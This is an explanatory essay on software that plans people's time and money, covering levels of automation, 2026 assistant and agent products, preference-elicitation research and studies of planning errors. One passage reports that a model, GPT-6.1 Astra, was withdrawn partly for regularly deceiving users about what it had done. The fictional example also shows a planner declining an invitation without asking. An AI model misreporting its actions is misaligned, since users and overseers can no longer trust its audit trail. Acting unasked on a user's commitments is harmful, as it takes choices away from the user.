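# Letting software plan your time and money: effects on plans, skill and self-knowledge

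## What handing over a schedule or a budget involves

A planner is software that proposes or carries out an allocation of a person's time or money. An allocation divides limited hours or money among competing uses, such as an evening between work and the gym or a paycheck between rent and restaurants. Simple planners are old. A standing order at the bank moves a fixed sum into savings every payday, and robo-advisors, automated services that recommend or manage an investment portfolio, have existed for years. In 2026 OpenAI and Meta released general-purpose assistants that can read a person's bank records or calendar, propose an allocation and, in some cases, carry it out. Delegation means giving a planner part of this work, whether gathering facts, proposing, deciding or acting.

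### One week

Ruth, a fictional woman who earns $110,000 a year, has linked her bank accounts and calendar to such an assistant. Her budget comes from a sample in OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced a feature that connects the chatbot to bank accounts.

On Sunday evening, 10 May, she asks how to save a little more over the summer. The planner totals her spending since 1 February: about $2,150 on groceries and household goods, $1,620 on dining and drinks, $1,450 on transport, $1,250 on shopping and $420 on subscriptions and bills. It proposes monthly limits of $450 for dining, $300 for shopping and $400 for transport, a weekly grocery target of $125 to $150, and cancelling a few subscriptions. It estimates that these changes would save about $705 a month and advises her to send $500 of that to savings automatically. She sets up the transfer.

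On Monday Ruth's planning software lays out her working week, with two mornings for a report due on Friday and the gym on Wednesday evening. She moves one block and accepts the rest. On Tuesday somebody invites her to speak at an event on Wednesday evening, and the software declines because she has the gym then. Ruth finds out on Thursday when she reads the log. That day the software also finds a birthday present for her brother and puts it in the shopping basket, and she approves the payment with a fingerprint. On Friday her pay arrives and $500 goes out of her account.

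Relying on a planner means acting on its output, and reliance becomes excessive when a person follows advice they had reason to reject. Ruth had reason to reject the savings figure. The totals cover 98 days, so she had been spending about $500 a month on dining, and a $450 ceiling saves her about $50. OpenAI's sample puts that saving at $200. The same calculation for the other categories puts the whole plan's savings at between $240 and $350 a month, half the stated total at best. If her current account was level before, it now shrinks by $150 or more each month. This is a marketing illustration with rounded numbers, so it is weak evidence of how often the live product makes mistakes. On OpenAI's own benchmark of difficult personal finance tasks, which more than 50 finance professionals helped to grade, the feature's default model scored 79 out of 100. The illustration does show, though,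 that catching this kind of mistake depends on having a rough idea of one's monthly restaurant bill.

### Four degrees of delegation

Ruth handed over different amounts of work on different days. On Sunday the planner reported facts, then recommended a budget. It acted on the birthday present after getting approval, and on the speaking invitation without it.

These four degrees simplify a scheme from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, which draws many of its examples from aviation. The paper splits a task that people share with machines into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. For the decision stage, the paper uses a ten-step scale. At step 1 the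 computer gives no help. At step 2 it offers a full set of alternatives, at step 3 a short list and at step 4 a single suggestion. At step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From step 7 upward the computer acts first. At step 7 it always reports afterwards, at step 8 it reports if asked, at step 9 it reports only if it decides to, and at step 10 it ignores the person altogether.

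| Degree | Calendar | Money | Place in the 2000 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports facts | Counts the hours Ruth spent in meetings last month | Totals her restaurant spending | Automated information stages, decision step 1 |
| Recommends | Proposes two mornings for the report | Proposes a $450 ceiling on dining | Decision steps 2 to 4 |
| Acts after approval | Sends a meeting request once she confirms it | Pays for the present after her fingerprint | Decision step 5 |
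| Acts alone | Declines an invitation that clashes | Moves $500 on payday | Decision steps 6 to 10 |

The last row groups arrangements that feel very different in practice. Ruth has far more control over a planner that gives her an hour to stop a payment than over one that pays and files the receipt where she never looks. The degrees apply to tasks rather than products, since the same assistant can recommend a budget and answer invitations unsupervised.

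Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to judge a level of automation first by its effects on the human operator. These effects included mental workload, awareness of the situation, loss of skill, and complacency, meaning reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. They had in mind professional operators with training and a duty to watch the machine, and Ruth has neither the training nor the duty.

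### What the products do

ChatGPT's finance feature stays within the first two degrees. OpenAI opened it to US Pro subscribers on 15 May 2026, when the plan cost $100 a month according to Quartz, and extended it to the cheaper Plus plan in late June. Users link their accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions. The chatbot can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts. It cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts, so Ruth had to set up the transfer herself.

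Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presented Muse on 8 September as a personal agent, meaning software that acts on a user's behalf as well as answering questions. Once a person shares a goal, Muse helps them "coordinate their time and resources, then advances the work on its own", according to the company's blog post as quoted in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). It can also fill out forms and negotiate. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) adds that it keeps working after the user closes the app, makes suggestions nobody asked for and pays through Link, Stripe's payment service. A separate system called Sentinel allows low-risk tasks but asks before anything consequential, and every action leaves an audit trail.

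Muse therefore works at the third and fourth degrees at once, and the border between them depends on what Sentinel treats as consequential. Payments clearly qualify. Declining a speaking invitation involves no money and might be treated as low-risk, though Ruth could have cared about it more than about any purchase that week. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). That would give Meta a financial interest in users spending money rather than saving it, but it is unclear whether this will affect what Muse proposes.

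OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, agents that run continuously, each with its own cloud computer and browser. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that they can connect to more than 4,000 apps and ask for approval before sensitive actions. The company says they can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). When the technology journalist Casey Newton tried one, it turned down a radio show's request that conflicted with his schedule, much as Ruth's planner did.

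Dots became able to make payments on 13 November. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a digital wallet that lets a dot pay without access to the card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Only Pro subscribers in the US could use it at first. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI says users will eventually delegate purchases entirely by setting spending limits, categories or time periods and approving those purchases in advance. Ruth would then approve a rule and might never look at the individual purchase, so this counts as the dot acting alone even though her consent is on record.

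How much a person can delegate depends partly on whether sellers let the software use their sites. Steele reports that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines announced limits in November on agents' access to its digital platforms.

All four degrees depend on the planner's reports being true, because an audit trail or an approval screen protects Ruth only if it matches what the software did. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots launched on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which the company says is much better aligned.

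OpenAI said in May that more than 200 million people a month came to ChatGPT for budgeting, questions about investments, planning for future goals and the like. By November, 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week for all purposes. Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The 200 million includes anyone who asked once how to pay off a credit card, and the 10 million includes people who opened a Muse account and forgot about it. None of these figures measures how many people let software set their schedule or divide their pay, and neither do surveys of what people would like to delegate. The figures suggest that asking software for advice about money is already widespread, while handing over the decisions seems to be new and the number of people doing it is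 unknown.

### What Ruth might stop knowing

Self-knowledge here means a person's accurate beliefs about how they spend their money and time, how they are likely to behave, what they want and what they can do. Planning software affects each of these four kinds of belief differently.

Records show where time and money go, and bank data will usually be more accurate than memory. One of the sample prompts that Quartz listed for the finance feature reads "I feel like I've been spending more recently. Has anything changed?" A person who reads the answer learns about their own spending. In *I let ChatGPT look at my bank account and survived*, the reviewer Schwartz (2026) reported that the feature gave him a new view of how he spends his money. Linking accounts can also leave people knowing less. Dylan Lerner, a banking analyst interviewed in American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration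 for ChatGPT Pro users*, pointed out that a chatbot without account data had to ask about every dollar of a customer's financial life, and that this friction has largely disappeared. Answering those questions was tedious but made people look up their own figures, whereas Ruth, with linked accounts, can get a tailored budget without learning what she spends.

Knowing what one will probably do requires a forecast. Ruth may know that she spends $500 a month on dining and still be wrong to think she will keep to $450. Past transactions help with the forecast, and planning software has more of them to hand than she does. But it lacks facts she hasn't told it, such as her plan to change jobs in August. OpenAI's feature lets users add this kind of information, such as a debt to their parents or a car they are saving for, and stores it as "financial memories" for later conversations. The forecast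 is therefore better when she knows her own plans well.

The software also has to work out what its user wants. A large restaurant bill might mean that Ruth loves eating out with friends, or that she gets home too late to cook and resents the cost. Her bank records don't show which, but the right budget depends on it. Finding out what a person wants, by asking or by observing their choices, is called preference elicitation, and the new agents do it continuously. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement, says that a dot learns its user's preferences and way of thinking as they work together, and that its real value shows when it delivers finished work before the user has thought to ask. This is attractive if Ruth already knows what she wants, but less clearly so if she would have worked that out by asking for the work herself.

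The fourth kind is knowing how good one is at planning. After a year of balanced budgets, Ruth could conclude that she is good with money, when she has only learned how well the planner works.

Skill, by contrast, is the ability to draw up a workable budget or timetable. Losing an ability through lack of practice is called deskilling, and a person can be aware that it is happening. Someone who says "I couldn't do my own budget any more" has lost the skill and knows it. A person can also keep the skill while losing track of their spending. A retired accountant who leaves the household money to software may have no idea how much was spent last month, yet could work it out in an afternoon.

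Agency, a person's capacity to set their own ends and direct their actions by them, is also distinct from skill and self-knowledge. A man who knows he is bad with money, decides he wants to own a flat by forty, and instructs a planner to get him there has little skill but plenty of agency. Ruth's situation on Tuesday is closer to the opposite. She plans well and knows her own habits, but the planner put a gym session ahead of an invitation without involving her in the choice. One such evening is trivial, but a few hundred would add up to a way of spending her time that she never chose, unless the planner was following priorities she had set and still held.

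People sometimes lose little by handing over a task. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, Megan Roszak, an executive coach and mother of twins in San Francisco, says an agent from the company Wajo got her $250 back by handling returns of online purchases that she once wouldn't have bothered with, and saved her about 40 minutes by booking an appointment with her electric company. She seems to have given up no skill or insight by delegating these chores. Someone who lets software divide her pay cheque between restaurants and savings may lose more, because making that decision herself may be part of how she learns how much she values eating out.

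AI planners are too new for anyone to have followed their users over years. Much of the best evidence comes from older arrangements: automatic bill payment, robo-advice, recommender systems, cockpit automation, and couples in which one partner runs the finances. Each resembles an AI planner only in some respects, so the findings apply unevenly to the question of which parts of planning a person can hand over without loss.

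## How a planner turns goals into an allocation of time or money

Ruth's goal was to save a little more over the summer, and a planner has to turn that into particular sums on particular days. This takes six steps: collecting facts, eliciting preferences, setting limits, computing an allocation, acting on it, and updating it as things change. Products often combine these steps, especially when one language model does most of them in a single reply, but each step can fail in a different way.

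### What can go wrong at each step

Bank records and calendars supply many of the facts, and the planner has to ask for the rest. *ScheduleMe* (Wijerathne, Nimasha and colleagues, 2025) describes a calendar assistant in which a supervising language model asks one question at a time until it has an event's title, date and time. This design works when the designers know in advance which facts a task needs, but it would not prompt the assistant to ask about Ruth's plan to change jobs in August.

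The planner also needs information about how much Ruth values a larger savings balance compared with dinners out. This is usually the hardest information to get, and researchers have tried several quite different methods.

Limits keep the plan feasible. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) contains a set of rules for turning written advice into dollar amounts for one year. Spending must equal after-tax income plus withdrawals from savings minus contributions to savings, and withdrawals from an account can't exceed its balance. If the advised contributions are more than the person can afford, the rules reduce them all in proportion until they fit. If the advice mentions neither spending nor saving, the rules set spending equal to after-tax income. The result always adds up, but reducing every contribution in proportion is itself a decision about what matters. It cuts payments into an emergency fund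 along with share purchases, though someone short of money might want to keep paying into the fund and stop buying shares.

Ruth's inflated savings estimate came from a mistake in the computing step, where language models also make mistakes that are harder to see. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four OpenAI models build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from a menu of 20 products, then fitted simple statistical models to find which facts about a client predicted the portfolio. For most of the language models, the client's own description of their risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and investment horizon counted for much less and income for very little, although legal standards require advisers to consider a client's full circumstances. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used the facts more evenly, so the problem may shrink as models improve,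 though Ross and Lo doubt that scale alone will remove it. A client would struggle to notice the problem because each portfolio looks reasonable by itself, and the pattern only shows up in a comparison of portfolios across people with different incomes.

Software can fail to carry out a plan even when the plan is good. Wijerathne and colleagues gave their assistant 20 commands in each of six languages, and it carried out all 20 in English. In the other five languages, it handled 24 of 25 requests to schedule an event but only 31 of 50 to edit or delete one. It sometimes translated event titles into English, which made the events harder to match later. The tests were tiny and used GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, so the exact rates mean little now. But it makes sense that changing an event is riskier than adding one, since the software first has to find the right event.

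A planner that updates its plans must also set how often to ask clients about their preferences again. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) presents a mathematical model of an investor whose tolerance for risk changes over time. She overstates her fear of risk after the market falls and understates it after the market rises. A robo-advisor that asks constantly picks up these moods, while one that rarely asks works from old information. The model has a single best frequency, which is lower for clients who react strongly to recent returns and higher for clients whose circumstances change quickly. Wealthfront, one of the first robo-advisors, limited clients to one change of risk score a month and encouraged anyone who attempted more than three in a year to try another investment manager. A similar problem probably affects household budgets. If Ruth revises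 hers the day after an expensive weekend, it may be stricter than the one she would choose in a calmer week.

### Asking, watching and talking

The simplest way to find out what people want is to ask them. According to *Robo-advising* (2019), Wealthfront asked its investors how they would react to large losses in a falling market, and whether they cared more about gains, losses or both equally. These questions are quick, but people have to predict their reaction to something that may never have happened to them. Stating risk aversion as a single number is harder still, because, as Wang and Wong (2026) point out in *PreFER*, the client has to understand what that number does in the planner's formula.

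Wang and Wong would have the client score proposals instead. The planner describes an investment's possible gains and losses, and the client scores how well it suits her and says whether it is too cautious or too risky. The planner treats the score as the probability that she would accept the proposal and uses it to update its estimate of her risk aversion. Wang and Wong prove that error-free scores identify her risk aversion exactly if the dollar amount she is willing to risk does not depend on her wealth. They also prove that, with noisy scores, the probability of an acceptable recommendation approaches one as the exchanges continue. Both results assume an idealised client, and real clients may be less consistent.

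A planner can also learn from past choices. *Robo-advising* proposes watching which portfolios an investor picks as market conditions change. She doesn't have to put her wants into words, but each choice takes time for research or expert advice. The planner can infer what she wants only if it assumes something about how people choose. A common assumption is that they mostly pick what they like best, with some random mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that when this is wrong, for instance because the person looks only a few steps ahead, the inferences could be so poor that the software would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. But with a correct model of the person's irrationality, it learned more than it would have from a perfectly rational person.

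A conversation can bring out preferences that a form leaves out. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1 8B, a language model that was small even then, interview 64 volunteers, who each played one of three investors described in a short narrative. The model recovered 70% of the investors' preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert who did nine interviews. Its accuracy for the risk-taking investor was 53%, close to chance. Some volunteers confused growth stocks with value stocks, and the model sometimes recorded preferences that nobody had expressed, particularly when volunteers were unsure or contradicted themselves.

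The volunteers then discussed four shares with the advisor and ranked them, and the researchers compared each ranking with an expert's. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Generic advice, which ignored the investor's preferences, led to a correlation of 0.110. Personalised advice raised it to 0.481 when the interview had captured more than half of the preferences. When the interview had failed, the correlation was −0.228, worse than with generic advice. Only 29 people took part in this comparison, so the figures are rough. The volunteers rated the generic and personalised advisors similarly on almost every question, including trust.

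*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to talk with the user but infers the user's preferences separately. It keeps 200 candidate sets of weights on factors such as risk, fees and income. Each answer makes some sets more plausible and others less, and the system picks the next question by how much it should narrow down the ranking of portfolios. The language model phrases each question in ordinary English and converts free-text replies into evidence about the weights. The system can also ask the user to choose between two portfolios or set a rule, such as a ceiling on risk.

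In tests with five simulated investors and 75 portfolios, average regret (the gap in utility between the best portfolio and the recommended one) fell from 0.278 after one exchange to 0.038 after five. Regret after five exchanges was over 90% lower than with two earlier systems. A version that only offered choices between two portfolios improved more steadily and ended with lower regret for two of the investors, because a late question of a different type could make a good estimate worse. Every simulated investor had fixed weights from the start, whereas a real person may still be working out what they want as they answer.

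### Points for a to-do list

Falk Lieder and the Rationality Enhancement Group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen built a planner for deciding what to work on next. They start from the idea that people procrastinate because work is unpleasant now and its benefits come later. The planner calculates each task's long-term value and shows it as points, so that the task with the most points is the best one to do.

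*Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2021) presents the version for realistic to-do lists. Users enter their goals, each with a value and a deadline, and a time estimate for each task. In the paper's example, a student assigns a value of 1,000 to a course on the mathematics of machine learning, 500 to a seminar and 5,000 to a master's degree. Users state their preferences directly through these numbers, and everything the planner computes afterwards depends on them.

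The planner then treats the list as a semi-Markov decision process, a sequential decision problem in which actions can take different lengths of time. A state records which tasks the student has finished, and an action is either a remaining task or slacking off. Each unit of time spent working reduces the total reward. Finishing a goal adds the goal's value, less a penalty for missed deadlines, and slacking off adds a small constant reward. Since people tend to underestimate how long things take, the planner multiplies their time estimates by 1.39, a figure from a 1967 study of project planning by King and Wilson, and lets the actual duration vary randomly around the result. Three hours of exercises become four hours and eleven minutes on the student's list. Stojcheski and colleagues chose 1.39 because they had no better figure, and it will make the planned times too long for anyone who already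 estimates well.

The value of a state, V, is the largest total reward the person can expect from that point on, with later rewards counting slightly less. The standard way to compute it is value iteration, which starts with arbitrary values for all the states, then repeatedly replaces each with the largest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, until the values stop changing significantly. But *n* tasks have 2ⁿ possible combinations of finished and unfinished, so a list of 20 tasks already has more than a million states. The group's planner avoids this problem by choosing between goals separately and ordering the tasks within each goal by deadline. *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues, 2021) compared a later version with value iteration on 28 small lists. A simulated worker who always picked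 the task with the most points earned the same total reward under both methods.

The points come from reward shaping, which adds bonuses to a decision problem without changing which course of action is best. The bonus for a task is the expected value of the state after it minus the value of the state before it:

bonus = E[V(after)] − V(before)

Suppose, ignoring discounting, that Ruth's report is worth 100 points to her and consists of two tasks of two hours each. Each hour of work subtracts 5 points, and giving up to watch television earns 1. The report's worth minus the remaining work is 100 − 20 = 80 before she starts and 90 after one task. The first task therefore gets a bonus of 10, which offsets the 10 points subtracted for the work. Giving up gets a bonus of −80, because she loses everything the report would have brought her. On immediate rewards alone she would watch television, since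 1 is better than −10. With the bonuses, the first task scores 0 and television scores −79, so she picks the report even if she looks only two hours ahead. The planner then rescales the points so that they add up to the value of the goals, which gives each task 50.

The student's list for one Monday began with the exercises (686 points), writing them up (684), a reading (683) and the exam regulations (619). Until then, the group had tested its points only in small laboratory tasks.

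The method assumes that people always finish a task once they start it. It also gives leisure an arbitrary small value, and Stojcheski and colleagues left working out what leisure is worth to people for future work. This seems like a serious gap in a planner for someone's whole week, because the main limit on how much work it schedules in the evenings is then the number of working hours the user enters.

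Their version also assumed that people could finish everything on time, which Consul and colleagues corrected. In one example, a goal worth 5,000 needs 505 units of time but has a deadline of 50. The planner first schedules two smaller goals, worth 1,000 and 500, and then recommends slacking off, which scores higher than the best remaining task (10.11 versus 7.0). A list sorted by value would have put the impossible goal at the top. However, the planner treats the deadline as fixed and doesn't consider asking for an extension, as a person might.

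### Learning to settle calendar clashes

Putting a number on every goal is a lot of work for a busy person. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to learn priorities from the user's decisions. It tests language models on calendar clashes, in which several events overlap and the model has to accept one and decline the others. The benchmark, CalConflictBench, has ten invented users with jobs in research or business, each with a hidden set of priorities and a year of 104 clashes. The model can see the user's decisions in up to 20 earlier rounds.

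Each clash involved five events, so random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. GPT-5 was wrong 35% of the time and improved only slightly between the first and last quarters of the year. Several other models did not improve. The results suggest that access to past decisions is not enough for a model to work out the priorities behind them, though these models date from 2025 and newer ones may well do better.

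PEARL gives a small model, Qwen3-4B, a notebook that Li and colleagues call the Strategy Hub. It holds up to ten short notes about what the user seems to care about, and the model can read and revise them before each decision. After Ruth complained about the declined invitation, a note might read "speaking events come before the gym". The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives rewards. It gets a reward in each round for:

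- producing a valid answer
- accepting the right event
- ranking that event near the top
- using the notebook

The weight on using the notebook starts near 0.5 and falls to zero over the sequence of clashes, while the weight on ranking rises from near zero to 0.5. Training therefore favours gathering evidence about the user in early rounds and applying it in later ones. The model attempts each sequence eight times, and training strengthens a choice when the reward from that round onward is higher than in the other attempts.

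The untrained model had an error rate of 45%, or 41% with the notebook. Training on the correct answers without the notebook reduced the rate to 27%, and PEARL reached 12%. PEARL's error rate was also 76% lower in the last quarter of the year than in the first, which is good evidence that it was adapting to each user.

It is less clear how much of this would carry over to real calendars. The invented users follow rules tied to their jobs, and the same procedure generated the training calendars, so some of the gain may come from learning those rules. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions also depend on tiredness, stress or not being in the mood for meetings. The model is rewarded for any valid use of the notebook, whether or not its notes are accurate. It also always sees the user's correct decisions, which it wouldn't get from a person who has stopped reading the log.

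In one of their cases, a doctor's appointment overlaps with a meeting about a moderately serious technical incident. Qwen3-32B, without PEARL's training, put the meeting first, reasoning that people can generally reschedule medical visits. GPT-5 put the appointment first. Li and colleagues note that people often treat such appointments as fixed, so Qwen3-32B's mistake was partly in how it set limits. It considered moving an appointment that the user would have ruled out moving.

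### When delegation pays

Planners make mistakes about what people want, but people also plan badly for themselves. The following illustration, with invented numbers, compares the two. Ruth has 20 free hours a week for friends, exercise and learning Italian, and her utility is

U = 0.5 ln(friends) + 0.3 ln(exercise) + 0.2 ln(Italian)

where each activity stands for the hours she spends on it. The weights reflect how much each activity matters to her, and the logarithm means that every extra hour adds less than the one before. An extra hour adds roughly the weight divided by the hours already spent. In the best plan this has to be equal across activities, since otherwise she could gain by moving time from one to another. The hours must therefore be proportional to the weights, which gives 10, 6 and 4.

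Her loss compared with the best plan is the sum of *w* ln(*w*/*s*) over the three activities, where *w* is each activity's true weight and *s* is the share of time she actually gives it. A loss of *L* leaves her as well off as a perfectly planned week of 20e⁻ᴸ hours, so we can also express the loss as wasted time.

| Plan | Friends | Exercise | Italian | Loss | Equivalent hours wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
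| Best plan | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth's own plan | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0.062 | 1.2 |
| Planner that roughly understands her | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0.030 | 0.6 |
| Planner that misreads her | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0.275 | 4.8 |

The better planner halves Ruth's loss, even though it is wrong about how much she likes Italian. The worse one misallocates six hours instead of two, and the resulting loss is nine times as large, because loss in this model grows faster than the number of misallocated hours.

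Now suppose Ruth accepts a job in Milan, and her weights change to 0.2 for friends, 0.3 for exercise and 0.5 for Italian. If the planner keeps to 8, 6 and 6 hours, its loss rises to 0.117, or 2.2 hours a week. If Ruth notices the change and plans alone about as well as before, her loss is only 0.062. But if she carries on with 13, 5 and 2 out of habit, her loss is 0.624, far more than with the outdated planner.

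Delegation is therefore worthwhile as long as the planner's error about what the person wants does less harm than the person's own planning error. Delegating also takes time. In the original example, the planner saves Ruth a little over half an hour a week, so she gains nothing if she spends longer than that answering its questions and checking its plans. The comparison of errors also takes her weights as given and leaves out anything she might gain from doing the planning herself.

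*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers and acts on their underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. The robot does worse if it has the wrong model of what the person cares about or how rational they are, and the paper suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience. Takayanagi and colleagues found the same pattern in people. Advice helped them when the interview succeeded and misled them when it failed, although the experiment compared this advice with generic advice rather than with people's unaided choices.

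Ruth would need at least a rough idea of her weights to apply the condition to her own case. People who are vague about what they want might gain the most from a good planner, but they also have trouble telling whether theirs is good.

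## When a planner does better than the person

The worse Ruth plans on her own, the more she can gain from a planner. Some mistakes people make when planning alone are so large that even a mediocre planner could do better. The evidence that current software does so is weaker.

### Underestimating time

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had given. These averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. When asked to assume everything went as badly as it could, the students predicted 48.6 days on average, and about half missed even their own worst-case date.

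The planning fallacy is the belief that your own project will go to plan, even though you know that similar projects have usually run late. *Backward planning* reports that researchers have found people underestimating how long tasks will take in a wide range of personal, academic and work settings.

Students who expected to take longer still tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Software could therefore correct part of their bias by multiplying every prediction by the same number. The multiplier of 1.39 that Stojcheski and colleagues use would have raised the students' average prediction from 33.9 days to 47 and closed about 60% of the gap. But a correction that works on average can still be wrong for most individuals. The students' worst-case predictions were much less biased than their best guesses, yet their average error was about as large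 (23.2 days against 22.6), because some students were now too pessimistic while others were still too optimistic. A planner would probably do better with a record of how long each person's own projects had taken.

People have such a record in memory but tend not to use it. When Buehler and colleagues had participants think aloud while predicting, most described how the task ahead would go and paid little attention to earlier ones. They attributed past delays to causes that were outside their control and unlikely to recur. The bias toward short estimates disappeared when the researchers told participants to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions. People who predicted someone else's finishing time made more use of the past, but they overestimated it.

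A calendar planner is in a similar position to these observers. It can look up how long Ruth's last five reports took without explaining away any delays, but it may have no record that she has cleared her week for this report. The experiments didn't involve software, so this is only an analogy.

### Forgetting expenses

People also expect to spend less than they do, which researchers call expense prediction bias. Augenblick, Jack and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Failures and Consumption Smoothing*, studied a severe case among maize farmers in Zambia, who harvest once a year and have to live on the proceeds until the next harvest. Swanson, a co-author, gives an earlier and fuller account in *Essays in Development Economics* (2024). The researchers gave farmers an incentive to forecast accurately how much maize they would have left in three months. The average farmer overestimated by 81%,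 and more than 60% ended up with less than their worst-case forecast. Their non-food spending was twice what they had forecast.

According to the researchers, farmers know about these expenses but don't think of them when deciding what to spend. Income is easy to remember because nearly all of it comes from one harvest, while expenses are harder to remember because they are numerous and many are small or irregular.

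A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how forgetting a bill can leave someone worse off. A farmer has 120 bags of maize to last three periods of four months, and school fees worth 30 bags fall due in the last period. If he remembers the fees, he can eat 30 bags in each period. If he forgets them, he eats 40 bags in each of the first two periods, pays the fees in the third and has 10 bags left for food. With the logarithmic utility from Ruth's example, eating 40, 40 and 10 bags is only as good as eating about 25 in each period. Forgetting the fees is therefore as bad for him as losing 16% of his food, although he eats 90 bags in total either way.

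The field experiment ran from August 2019 to August 2020, according to its registration as *Cognitive constraints in consumption smoothing*. Some of the farmers planned with a board that showed pictures of seven categories of expense, including food, farm inputs, household supplies and medical costs. Each farmer got one thumbtack for every bag of maize he or she had and stuck the tacks onto the categories. Nobody suggested how to divide the tacks or mentioned expenses the farmer might have missed.

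Augenblick and colleagues report that the exercise led farmers to remember 36% to 60% more in expenses, mostly small, irregular and uncertain ones. Six weeks later, farmers who had used the board had 15% more savings than those who hadn't. They entered the hungry season, the lean months before the harvest, with an extra month's worth of savings, and their next crop brought in 9% more revenue. The revenue figure is the least certain, since in Swanson's version a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

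A separate experiment with 197 farmers tested whether the categories mattered. Farmers who used a board with only two categories, food and everything else, did not detectably change their estimates of non-food spending. The detailed board raised those estimates considerably. It also reduced what farmers would pay for a treat such as new clothes by 37% compared with the simpler board, presumably because they now felt poorer.

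So people can correct the error by planning for themselves, without advice or software. This also sets a higher standard for planners. It is fairer to compare a planner's budget with the one Ruth makes after half an hour of going through her expenses by category than with one she scribbles down on a Sunday evening, which would be easy to beat.

The researchers also ran a similar exercise with around 700 low-income Americans. The participants raised their estimates of both income and expenses, but expenses by considerably more. This suggests that people outside Zambia forget expenses too, though the survey measured only people's beliefs and did not track their savings. A planner with access to bank records has an advantage here because it can find last year's car insurance and dentist's bill in the transactions, but those records won't show a new expense such as a wedding the person has just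 been invited to.

### Planning well and not sticking to it

People can also run short because of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose Ruth counts everything after today at 70% of its value. A dull task takes 10 points of effort on Monday and brings 12 points of benefit on Tuesday. On Sunday both are in the future, so the task is worth 0.7 × (12 − 10) = 1.4 points and she plans to do it. On Monday the effort is immediate, so the task is worth 0.7 × 12 − 10 = −1.6 points and she puts it off.

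Swanson cites a 2005 study by Shapiro which found that recipients of US food stamps consume 10% to 15% fewer calories at the end of the month than at the start. Either present bias or forgetting about future expenses could explain this. The distinction matters for choosing a planner, because a forgetful person needs a list, while a present-biased person may already have a good list and ignore it. In Zambia, present bias seems unlikely to be the full explanation. The neglected expenses were largely school fees, farm inputs and medical costs, which hardly anyone finds tempting, and the board offered no reward for keeping to the plan.

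### A lifetime of taking the chatbot's advice

*AI Financial Advice*, published in July 2026 by the economists Taha Choukhmane, Tim de Silva and two colleagues, estimates what would happen to people who followed a language model's advice for their whole adult lives. The economists asked 1,000 US adults to write three prompts each, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They kept the prompts of 952 people. The descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

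The economists then simulated 1,000 people from age 22, with random pay changes, job losses and investment returns. Every year, each simulated person sent GPT-5.2 a prompt written by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures changed to match the simulated person's own. The simulated person then followed the advice.

The results looked much better than the respondents' real finances, at least by the standards of life-cycle theory, the usual economic account of how people should spread spending and investment risk over their lives. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and more than 20% in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, almost everyone invested in the stock market, mainly through diversified funds, and reduced the proportion of their wealth in shares after about age 45. Virtually everyone had more than $10,000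 by age 30.

These gains build up over many years. When the economists applied one round of advice to the respondents' actual finances, it raised stock market participation by 5 to 10 percentage points and the average share of wealth in equities by about 5 points. The simulation also leaves out borrowing, although "debt" was among the most prominent words in the prompts, so these results don't show whether someone who asks how to pay off three credit cards would get good advice.

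GPT-5.2's advice also departed from the theory in several ways:

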